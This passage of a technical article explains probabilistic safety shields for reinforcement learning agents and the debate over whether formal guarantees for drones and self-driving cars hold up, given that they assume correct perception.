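The risk has to refer to a limited period, because an event with even a tiny chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually. Designers therefore choose a horizon of $h$ steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$, assuming that the agent always takes the safest action. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

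$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The risk of an action is the average of these values over the states it can lead to, and the shield permits the action if this risk is at most a limit $\lambda$:

$$\sigma_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_h(s') \le \lambda.$$

Suppose the wind in the grid diverts the drone with probability 0.1. With one step to go, the safest action in 4B is north, which hits the building with probability 0.1, so $x_1(4B) = 0.1$. The value for 4A is also 0.1 at first, but with two steps to go it rises to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, because a drone that flies north without being diverted arrives in 4B and faces the same risk again. From 3A, north leads to 4B only with probability 0.1, so $x_2(3A) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Longer horizons don't change these values, and the value of every other free cell is 0.

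With $\lambda = 0.05$, the shield now lets the drone fly east from 2A, since the risk is $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. In 3A it permits north, with a risk of 0.01, but not east, with a risk of 0.181. If the wind then pushes the drone into 4B, the least risky action has a risk of 0.1, so the shield permits nothing and the drone is stuck. The drone would not get stuck on this route with a looser limit of 0.1, which would permit flying north from 4B, or with a stricter limit of 0.005, which would keep it out of 3A.

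*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), avoids the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. With a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield permits an action if

$$\delta \cdot \sigma_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \sigma_h(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available. But if the safest action leads to a crash with probability 0.6, the shield allows even an action that is certain to cause one. If the safest action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with nonzero risk.

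Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a ten-step horizon and a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. In a small maze with one ghost, shielding raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much higher. Ten steps were too few to detect that the ghosts were surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

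A longer horizon would have required more computation and relied more on the learned model, whose errors accumulate with each step. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects reduced the number of states in one maze from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$. To make the computation feasible, Jansen and colleagues also treated each ghost separately and ignored any too far away to matter. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on one processor core.

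The second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues varies the risk limit. A drone must deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind displaces it. The shields look 20 steps ahead and allow a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. The agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent. They flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent, while the zero-risk agent took a long way round. In both demonstrations, the shield had the drones' exact positions, so the results don't show how a shield performs when that information is wrong.

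### How small risks add up

The absolute shield checks actions one at a time, but it guarantees safety for the whole run because any number of steps with zero risk have zero total risk. Small positive risks accumulate, which Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate with a chain of states $S_0$ to $S_4$. In each of the first four states, action A moves safely to the next state. Action B moves to the next state with probability 0.9 and leads to an accident with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of an accident over the four steps to be at most 0.1.

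In $S_0$, the shield permits B, because the agent can take A from then on, which keeps the total risk at 0.1. In $S_1$ the same calculation gives the same answer, and the shield permits B again. It looks only at the best possible future and takes no account of risks already taken. An agent that takes B every time has an accident with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344,$$

more than three times the intended limit, although every one of its actions passed the check.

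The shield could instead remember that the agent has already used up its allowance, but Könighofer and colleagues consider such rules conservative and hard to compute. The rules would penalise an agent for a past risk that turned out well. Forbidding B altogether would work in this chain, but in other systems a similar ban can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues therefore accept the weaker guarantee.

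Scarbro and colleagues proved how weak it can be. If perception is correct, the agent starts in a state with a permitted action, and it never reaches a stuck state, then a shield with limit $\lambda$ ensures that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{accident within } n \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

The bound holds because an action with a risk of at most $\lambda$ leads to an unsafe state in the next step with a probability of at most $\lambda$. Each step therefore preserves at least a share $1-\lambda$ of the probability of still being safe, and the no-stuck condition ensures that a permitted action is always available. For $\lambda = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the bound is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, so a limit of 1% per action allows an accident in up to about 63% of runs of 100 steps. To keep the total below 1%, the designer would need a limit of about 0.01% per action.

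This bound is the best that holds in general, and the chain reaches it exactly for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $n = 4$. The horizon $h$ does not appear in the formula, so a longer horizon does not improve the guarantee, though it may make a particular system safer. In the chain, a longer horizon changes nothing, because the shield can always find a future in which the agent takes only A.

The no-stuck condition is demanding because no general limit on the probability of getting stuck is possible. Scarbro and colleagues show this by constructing a system in which an action that the shield permits leads almost certainly to a stuck state. Designers therefore have to check their own model for stuck states before deployment. They can also specify a fallback, such as landing, handing over to a person, or taking the least risky action, but the bound does not cover what happens once the system is stuck.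 In the grid, a drone stuck in 4B that falls back on flying north hits the building with probability 0.1, twice the shield's intended limit.

### Guaranteeing the total risk

A shield with a memory can limit the total risk, but sometimes only by interfering with agents that would have respected the limit anyway. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any limit $\nu$ on the probability of an accident strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without such interference. When $\nu = 0$, the absolute shield meets both requirements.

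Their proof needs only five states. Suppose $\nu = 0.5$ and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side it can take a safe action or a reckless one that is certain to cause an accident. An agent that is reckless on only one side has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but an agent that is reckless on both sides has a total risk of 1. When an agent on the left is about to take the reckless action, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the reckless action on the right, which interferes with the acceptable agent that is reckless only there. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable agent that is reckless only on the left.

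A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever having an accident from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability after taking action $a$. For an agent that doesn't randomise its choices, the shield keeps a running total of the risk incurred so far,

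$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{path to } s_k)\,\big[Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\big],$$

and permits an action if the total stays within $\nu - V(s_0)$. In the chain, the first B adds 0.1. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which would exceed the limit of 0.1, so the shield blocks it. The rule works there because the chain has no side branches. In the example with left and right, it allows recklessness on both sides, since each adds only 0.5, and the total risk is 1.

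The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It always keeps the total within the limit, but it allows the agent more freedom only after the agent has acted safely. In the chain, the agent must take A three times before the shield permits B in $S_3$. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the absolute shield.

Shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated lie between the two. A saturated shield respects the limit, but any shield that allowed all the same policies and at least one more would exceed it. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness on the left and another allows it on the right. To approximate such shields, Heck and colleagues start with one that permits only the safest actions. They then go through the agent's recorded choices, together with the events that led up to them, and permit a choice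 only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still has a total risk of at most $\nu$. The order matters because permission granted on the left uses up the allowance for the right.

The records can come from a log or from the agent's own runs. If they come from the agent's own runs, the shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit recklessness on whichever side the agent took, left or right, and so break the limit.

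In one simulated drone delivery task, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. With the limit set at 0.2, the shields compared as follows:

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.000 | 21% |
| Limit on the risk each choice adds | 0.240 | almost 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built during use | 0.160 | 54% |

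The new shields are not always better. A more cautious agent in the same task crashed with probability 0.014 on its own. The limit on added risk permitted almost every action, and the agent stayed well within the required 0.2. The shield built from a log still blocked about 14% of the agent's choices, because it must ensure safety for any agent that takes only permitted actions, including agents far more reckless than this one.

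The largest model in these experiments had 87,000 states, and every shield answered at least 700 queries per second. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole MDP, including every transition probability. Their running totals also depend on knowing which states the agent has visited, so one wrong state estimate can distort the permitted risk for the rest of the run.

### Convergence to the best safe policy

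Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield doesn't prevent a learning algorithm from converging. A fixed shield and its environment form another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The argument requires that the agent can see the shield's internal state, unless the environment's current state already determines it. In the tank example, the agent would need to know how long ago the valve switched. A post-shield must also choose its substitute actions by a rule that doesn't change over time. If an algorithm has no convergence guarantee without a shield, this argument doesn't give it one.

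The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits. With an absolute shield and an exact model, this is also the best safe policy, because the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. A coarse model may rule out policies that are safe in reality. If a shield limits only the risk of each action, the best permitted policy may exceed the intended total risk, as in the chain if B earns more than A. The result of Heck and colleagues means that a shield that does limit total risk may exclude the best safe policy. For example, if the greater reward is on the right and the shield has already allotted the allowed risk to the left, the agent will never collect that reward.

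The argument doesn't cover shields that keep changing. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening or relaxing the risk limit as the agent learns, and Jansen and colleagues loosen theirs when the agent stops making progress. Both may help in practice, but they change the MDP while the algorithm is learning in it.

The table compares these guarantees with the limit on expected cost used in constrained MDPs. Both that limit and a limit on the total risk per run permit some accidents during training.

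| Guarantee | During training | In use | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No violation in any run | The same, while the shield stays on | The agent starts in the winning region, the model includes everything the environment can do, and the state estimate is correct |
| Risk of each action over a horizon, at most $\lambda$ | After each permitted action, the agent can still keep the risk over the next $h$ steps within $\lambda$; over $n$ steps, the total is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$ | The same, while the shield stays on | The transition probabilities and the state estimate are correct; the bound on the total also requires a start with a permitted action and no stuck states |
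| Total risk per run, at most $\nu$ | At most $\nu$ in each run, whatever the agent tries | The same, while the shield stays on | The designer knows the whole MDP, and the shield knows the true states along the path |
| Expected cost, at most $d$ | Depends on the method; some prove with high probability that every policy they try respects the limit | Average cost within $d$ if training succeeded; single runs can be unsafe | The cost signal is correct, and conditions in use match those in training |

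## The case for guarantees that hold relative to a model

Every guarantee described so far depends on a correct state estimate, as researchers who build shields acknowledge. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model" and that it may be unrealistic to assume that the shield knows the precise state.

They still consider shields worth having, mainly because a shield lets a neural network pursue the task while a model limits what the network may do. Neural networks can learn useful behaviour that nobody knows how to write down, but they have no guarantees. Reasoning from a model provides guarantees that don't depend on training data, but it performs less well and is hard to scale up. With the two combined, designers can change the agent's task, reward or learning algorithm and keep the same shield, as long as the safety rule and the environment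 stay the same.

### Separating decisions from perception

A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian because it failed to detect them, or because it detected them and drove on anyway. A safety check that has been proved correct rules out the second cause, so anyone investigating a crash can concentrate on perception and the other stated assumptions, such as the strength of the brakes.

Bad decisions are common enough to be worth preventing. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment, the ordinary agent crashed from most starting states even though it knew the exact state, so better perception could not have prevented the crashes.

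How much a proved check achieves depends on which part of the system fails more often. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747's control laws. Such a backup makes sense if the controller is the most complex part of the system. In a self-driving car, they argue, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. A safety controller that gets its information from the main perception system has to trust that system, which nobody can verify because nobody can state precisely what it should output for each image. For cars, a proof about decisions may therefore remove only the smaller risk, that of control errors.

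Giving the check a simpler perception system of its own doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with snow and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances using laser pulses. A check that treats snowflakes as obstacles will brake unnecessarily. A crude filter may remove real obstacles along with the snow, and a good filter is probably too complex to verify.

Jackson and colleagues make the main system submit evidence that the path ahead is clear. To keep driving, it must select laser readings that cover the path, each signed by the sensor so that the main system can't forge it. Each reading shows that nothing blocked the line between the sensor and the point of reflection, so a dense enough set rules out any obstacle above a certain size. The check only has to examine these readings. Jackson and colleagues tried this on a race car and formally verified the laser check,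 but they didn't verify a camera-based version for lane-following. For obstacles, the design only has to assume that the laser unit works properly, rather than that all perception is correct. The whole design starts from the correct-perception assumption, which is good evidence that identifying the assumption is useful.

### Models that don't have to be exact

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending model-based guarantees to AI systems in general. The proposal has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model. A shield has counterparts to all three in its transition model, its safety rule and the computation that decides which actions to permit.

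An obvious worry is that no model matches the world. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds by arguing that it doesn't have to. A model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50. This leaves the exact value open, but a designer can rely on it if it is true. What matters is that the model leaves out nothing that can really happen. In the notation used for shields, this means

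$$\text{Post}_{\text{real}}(s,a) \subseteq \text{Post}_{\text{model}}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

A model that meets this condition is a sound over-approximation. Every real step is also a step in the model, so every real run is also a run of the model. If none of the model's runs reaches an unsafe state, no real run does either. The model may also contain steps that never happen, and the shield guards against those too, which reduces performance but not safety. Prebet and colleagues used this idea when they let the other car brake or accelerate in any way within physical limits. The same idea applies to the starting state, since the designer only needs to know a set of states that includes it.

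The argument is valid, but it doesn't justify the correct-perception assumption, because perception is also part of what the model has to describe. Let $M(s)$ be the set of state estimates that the model considers possible when the true state is $s$. With $\omega$ and $\rho$ again standing for the observation and perception functions, a sound model requires

$$\{\rho(o) : \omega(s,o) > 0\} \subseteq M(s).$$

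$M(s)$ must include every estimate that the network could produce in that state. The correct-perception assumption sets $M(s) = \{s\}$. If the network can make any mistake, this model omits an estimate that the network could produce, so it is not sound by Ammann's standard.

Ammann's argument therefore supports choosing a larger $M(s)$, but it doesn't determine how large. A set containing every state would be sound, but the check could then permit only actions that are safe in all states, so a car would have to stay parked. Choosing a smaller set requires knowing which errors perception can make.

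A good model is also easy to mistake for a sound one. A safety proof needs a certified bound on the model's error, but a model can be useful without one. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound.

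### Assumptions that others can examine

Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. Testing also relies on such beliefs, since a million safe miles driven by autonomous cars are evidence about the next million only if conditions stay similar. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around these cars after getting used to them.

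They also make a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better civil engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge designers rely on models too, but their models describe loads and materials that engineers can measure. There is no comparably reliable theory of when a perception network will fail.

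Formal methods don't always state their assumptions. The stop-sign formula, for example, leaves the assumption of correct perception implicit, and a reader could easily miss it. Even an explicit assumption is useful only if someone can test it. An engineer can measure on a track whether the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared. But the assumption that the state estimate is correct, taken literally, is false for any real camera system, and it doesn't specify how large an error would matter.

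Guarantees that hold relative to a model make the safety specification easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that designers can define safety for a whole vehicle even if they can't define correct object detection. A rule about the distance between cars and pedestrians is simple to state, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

They also make a stronger claim, that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means. This is plausible if "ensure" means establishing safety in advance with high confidence. But a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it, and testing may provide enough confidence for less dangerous uses.

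### How far a car would have to drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much test driving a purely statistical safety case would need. Let $F$ be the highest acceptable failure rate per mile. A car with exactly this rate would complete $n$ miles without a failure with probability $(1-F)^n$. To conclude with confidence $C$ that the true rate is no higher than $F$, the tester needs this probability to fall to $1-C$, which gives

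$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}.$$

In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If some deaths do occur during the test, or if the aim is to show that the cars are better than human drivers, the distances are much longer:

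| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

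For deaths, the second and third aims would take the 100-car fleet about 400 and 500 years.

The fleet size no longer looks realistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that large could cover the distance, but its cars would already be on the road, so the evidence would come after the decision to release them. The table also shows that testing is quite practical for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

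Changes to the software are a more lasting problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. Demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They argue that if a single line of the planning software then changes, testing must start again, because the new version might fail in new ways. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, since a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for the next. The new policy might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that new equipment and new operating areas can also make past data less predictive.

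Rare events are a further problem for testing, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains. An event that happens once in 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of that length. If there are a hundred different events like this, the test will miss about 37 of them. Together, those 37 will occur about once every 2.7 million miles in use.

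Starting again from zero is a worst case, since engineers often have good reason to think that a small change leaves most behaviour as it was. A proof still has an advantage, because the guarantee holds without any new driving when designers retrain an agent behind a shield. If they retrain the perception network, however, they have to test the correct-perception assumption again. Kalra and Paddock still recommend road tests, supplemented with simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

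### Adding measured sensor failures to a proof

Supporters of formal guarantees for cars have suggested treating perception like any other component with a known failure rate. Engineers would measure how often the sensors and their software fail, and prove that the car drives safely when they don't. The proof excludes accidents caused by the car as long as all its assumptions hold, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the car causes an accident}) \le \mathbb{P}(\text{perception fails}) + \mathbb{P}(\text{another assumption fails}).$$

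This puts a measurable number in place of the assumption that perception is always correct. The inequality holds even if the failures are not independent.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a design along these lines. For driving decisions, they use formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which cover matters such as safe distances. They validate perception separately on recorded data. This is possible because recorded scenes don't react to what the car does, so engineers can run the same recordings through each new version of the software. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to validate perception, compared with the billion hours needed to test the whole car.

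Each detection system can be less reliable if at least two independent systems are used to detect each object. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if each of two systems fails with probability at most $1/n$ and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability at most $1/n^2$. Two systems that each fail about once in 32,000 hours would therefore fail together about once in a billion hours.

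The argument depends on the failures being independent, but heavy snow can blind a camera and a laser at the same time. If just 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, joint failures occur about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times too often. Testing each system separately would not reveal this.

The required failure rate also depends on how often the car relies on perception. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If perception fails once in a million decisions, the guaranteed probability of an hour without an accident is about 96.5%. Guaranteeing at most one accident per billion hours would require a failure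 rate of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ per decision. These figures are pessimistic, because a single misread image rarely causes a crash and the next image often corrects it. But to claim a better number, a designer has to show which errors are harmless.

A measured failure rate is also valid only for conditions like those in the recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that a car's own decisions can change what its sensors detect, and suggest adding altered versions of the recorded data to compensate. New kinds of objects and situations are harder to compensate for. Ammann quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich as saying that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require perfect knowledge of how uncertain the system should be.

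Ammann replies that designers can require only that the main controller stay within states from which a simpler backup controller can recover, rather than define safety in every respect. This makes the specification easier to write, but it doesn't answer the objection about perception, since the system still has to estimate whether it is in one of those states. Monitors that check for broken assumptions at run time offer some further protection.

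### What supporters concede

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose formal driving rules meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. The researchers point out that the rules can't keep a car out of every accident, since a car boxed in by traffic can do nothing to stop others from hitting it. What counts as causing an accident depends on assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians reasonably behave, and regulators would have to help set the values used in those assumptions.

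Ammann argues that guarantees suit fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as managing electrical grids or supply chains, but doesn't claim that they provide complete safety. Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Perception is probably a smaller obstacle in a power grid than in a car, since operators can measure voltages and currents directly instead of inferring the system's state from images.

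Könighofer and colleagues list obtaining a reliable world model and maintaining guarantees in a changing world among the open problems. Some supporters prefer to call such systems provably safe given certain assumptions, and to measure progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.

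## The case that correct perception is an unrealistic assumption

Supporters of formal guarantees concede that a proof holds only relative to a model. Critics argue that this limitation removes most of the guarantee's value, because the model of a robot or a car usually includes the assumption that perception is correct, which is almost never true. Some of these critics develop formal safety constraints themselves. Fulton and Platzer assumed in their 2018 theorem that the agent observes the whole state directly. A year later, Fulton and other researchers listed assumptions of this kind among those that fail in practice.

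### Assumptions that fail outside the simulator

Fulton and colleagues name three things that proofs about vehicles and robots usually assume the designer has:

- a symbolic description of the current situation, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least to within some error
- a model of what every agent might do in each state, including agents the designer does not control
- equations of motion accurate enough to predict how each action affects safety

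All three assumptions can fail in real autonomous systems. Designers can relax the ones about behaviour and motion by allowing for a wide range of possibilities. The assumption about the current situation is harder to relax, because a real car has to work out from its sensors whether there is a stop sign.

Hunt and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for reading object positions from the simulator's internal state. Fulton and Platzer's agent, for example, drove without crashing in an experiment that tested the rule for choosing actions but ruled out perception errors.

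Hunt and colleagues also object that the earlier methods calculate the reward from the same symbolic variables as the safety rule. In the video game *Road Runner*, which Fulton and colleagues use as a test, the player must avoid a car and a coyote and earns reward by picking up bird seed. The older approach would require the designer to do the extra work of extracting the seed's positions as well, even though they have nothing to do with safety.

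### How a car can pass every check and still overrun

In the running example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may accelerate if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away. Suppose the sign is 16 metres away, but the network consistently overestimates the distance by 2 metres.

| Moment | Speed | True distance | Estimated distance | Check on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m/s | 16 m | 18 m | Accelerating requires 17.35 m, so the check permits it |
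| After half a second | 11 m/s | 10.75 m | 12.75 m | Accelerating requires 20.15 m, so the car must brake |
| At rest | 0 m/s | 1.35 m past the sign | 0.65 m before the sign | The car appears to have obeyed the rule |

The car brakes fully as soon as the check requires it, and still overruns by 1.35 metres. The model monitor would not detect the fault either, because a constant error of 2 metres does not affect the change between readings. Even if the network's readings became correct after half a second, the car would need 12.1 metres to stop and have only 10.75.

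### A true theorem with an unlikely premise

The theorem is that the car never passes the sign if the estimate equals the true state at every check and the other assumptions hold. The estimate was wrong in this run, so the overrun does not refute the theorem.

The critics' charge is that the guarantee depends on something unlikely. If the other assumptions hold, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the car stays safe}) \ge \mathbb{P}(\hat{s}_t = s_t \text{ at every check } t).$$

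A distance estimated from a camera image is almost never exact, so the right-hand side is practically zero. The theorem then implies only that the probability of staying safe is at least zero, which is true of any car, even one with no safety check.

The car may still stop correctly on almost every trip, because an error of a few centimetres rarely changes a decision, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the theorem.

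A designer can try to replace the assumption of correct perception with a weaker one that real perception meets. Whether this works depends on what goes wrong. Perception can produce inexact estimates, miss an object, or misidentify it. The chosen variables may also omit something important, and nobody has a formal definition of correct vision to check a network against.

### Inexact positions

Inexact estimates are the easiest of these problems to handle. If the network overestimates the distance to the sign by at most $\delta$ metres, the check permits acceleration only when the true distance is at most $\delta$ metres short of what the car needs. The car therefore overruns by at most $\delta$ metres, and a designer who knows $\delta$ can prevent the overrun by adding $\delta$ to the required distance.

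Proofs that allow for such errors predate the criticism by Hunt and colleagues, although they concerned robot controllers in general rather than learning agents. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot can avoid obstacles despite bounded errors in its sensors and in how it carries out commands. Their hybrid programs can allow any sensor reading within an error range, so a better sensor doesn't necessarily require a new proof.

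This answers the objection that estimates are inexact, but only if the error has a known bound. The proof can't establish that bound because, as Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge, verification can't show whether a model is realistic.

### Missed and misclassified objects

A margin doesn't help if the network misses the sign altogether, because there is no estimated position to correct. Suppose the car is 16 metres from the sign, and the network doesn't detect it for one second while the car accelerates. In that second the car covers 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second. When the network detects the sign, the car is 5 metres away but needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it passes the sign at 9.7 metres per second, compared with 3.7 in the example with the 2-metre error.

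Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why a separate safety check may offer no protection against perception errors. They distinguish a local model, which records what is currently around the vehicle, from a domain model, which describes how those things move. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify a check that uses it. But in a self-driving car the local model typically comes from machine learning, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the perception system misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the check use a model without that pedestrian.

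Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several proposals, including the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. They conclude that such a check may be verified but is not assurable, meaning nobody can justify strong confidence in its protection.

Misclassification is dangerous when an object's predicted motion depends on its type. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the check will treat the pedestrian as immobile. Designers can avoid this by relying less on classification. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any continuous way up to a known maximum speed, so their proofs don't need a model of pedestrian behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety system that detects objects without classifying them and surrounds each with a conservative box. They add that even this simpler perception is hard to assure.

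The best defence against missed objects is to choose a task in which the safety check needs no learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Similarly, an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track instead of sharing the road.

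The nearest equivalent on ordinary roads is a simple automatic braking system. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, in American Automobile Association tests, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Some of these systems use learned perception themselves.

Proofs can also allow for known limits in a robot's sensor coverage. Mitsch and colleagues prove a property under which such a robot is responsible only for collisions in certain directions, such as to its front and sides. This accounts for a known blind spot, but it doesn't protect someone within the sensors' view whom the detector fails to report.

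In an experimental case study, Scarbro and colleagues found that a shield that accounts for perception errors can make an agent less likely to reach an unsafe state than a shield that assumes perfect perception.

### Variables that the model leaves out

Perfect estimates of $x$, $v$ and $m$ would not protect a child who runs into the road before the stop sign. The stop-sign model has no variable for the child, so the car could satisfy the proved rule, $x \le m$, and still hit the child.

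Designers leave some details out of the model deliberately, because a shield is easier to compute for a smaller model. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the model for a delivery drone might ignore temperature. That seems reasonable if the only danger is flying into a building, but temperature matters if cold weather shortens the battery's life and the drone could fall on someone.

The safety rule can also be too narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that self-driving cars create hazards other than collisions. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may still have kept a safe distance from everything around it.

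A sound over-approximation can account for an omitted influence if its effects on the modelled variables are bounded. For example, a designer who doesn't want to model the slope of the road can allow for a range of braking strengths. But the over-approximation doesn't cover a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as a child in the road. A model monitor doesn't help either, because the child doesn't disturb the car's motion until the collision.

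### No formal definition of correct vision

Nobody can prove that a perception network is correct without a definition of correct vision, and nobody can write down a formula that separates the images showing a stop sign 16 metres away from all the others. The number of possible images adds to the difficulty. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

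Researchers have therefore verified other properties of networks, mainly robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the output. But a robust network can still be wrong, for example if it fails to recognise a certain type of sign under every small change. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point when they write that the goal is accurate perception. They add that methods for guaranteeing robustness have so far worked only for relatively simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector.

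Fulton and colleagues think correct vision is hard to define in general, but suggest stating some properties that follow from the task. Many of these concern sequences of images, such as the requirement that an object not vanish from one frame to the next. In 2019 there were no suitable tools for verifying such properties. Verification tools for vehicles could handle change over time but typically worked with only 10 to 15 equations, while tools for neural networks could handle large images but did not model time.

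*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications as the reason why systems that rely on learned perception are hard to analyse. It also notes that engineers need specifications not only for proofs but also to test components separately and to divide a large system into modules.

One way round the problem is to start from the safety rule for the whole vehicle, which requires only that the true distance permit acceleration whenever the estimate does. Let $d$ be the true distance to the sign, $\hat{d}$ the estimate, and $D(v)$ the distance that the car needs in order to accelerate safely at speed $v$. If the car's speed is known exactly, the requirement is

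$$\hat{d} \ge D(v) \;\rightarrow\; d \ge D(v)$$

at every check. At 10 metres per second, $D(v)$ is 17.35 metres. An estimate of 25 metres when the sign is 19 metres away meets the requirement despite an error of 6 metres. An estimate of 18 metres when the sign is 16 metres away violates it, although the error is only 2 metres. If a missed sign counts as an infinite estimated distance, the requirement also covers dangerous misses.

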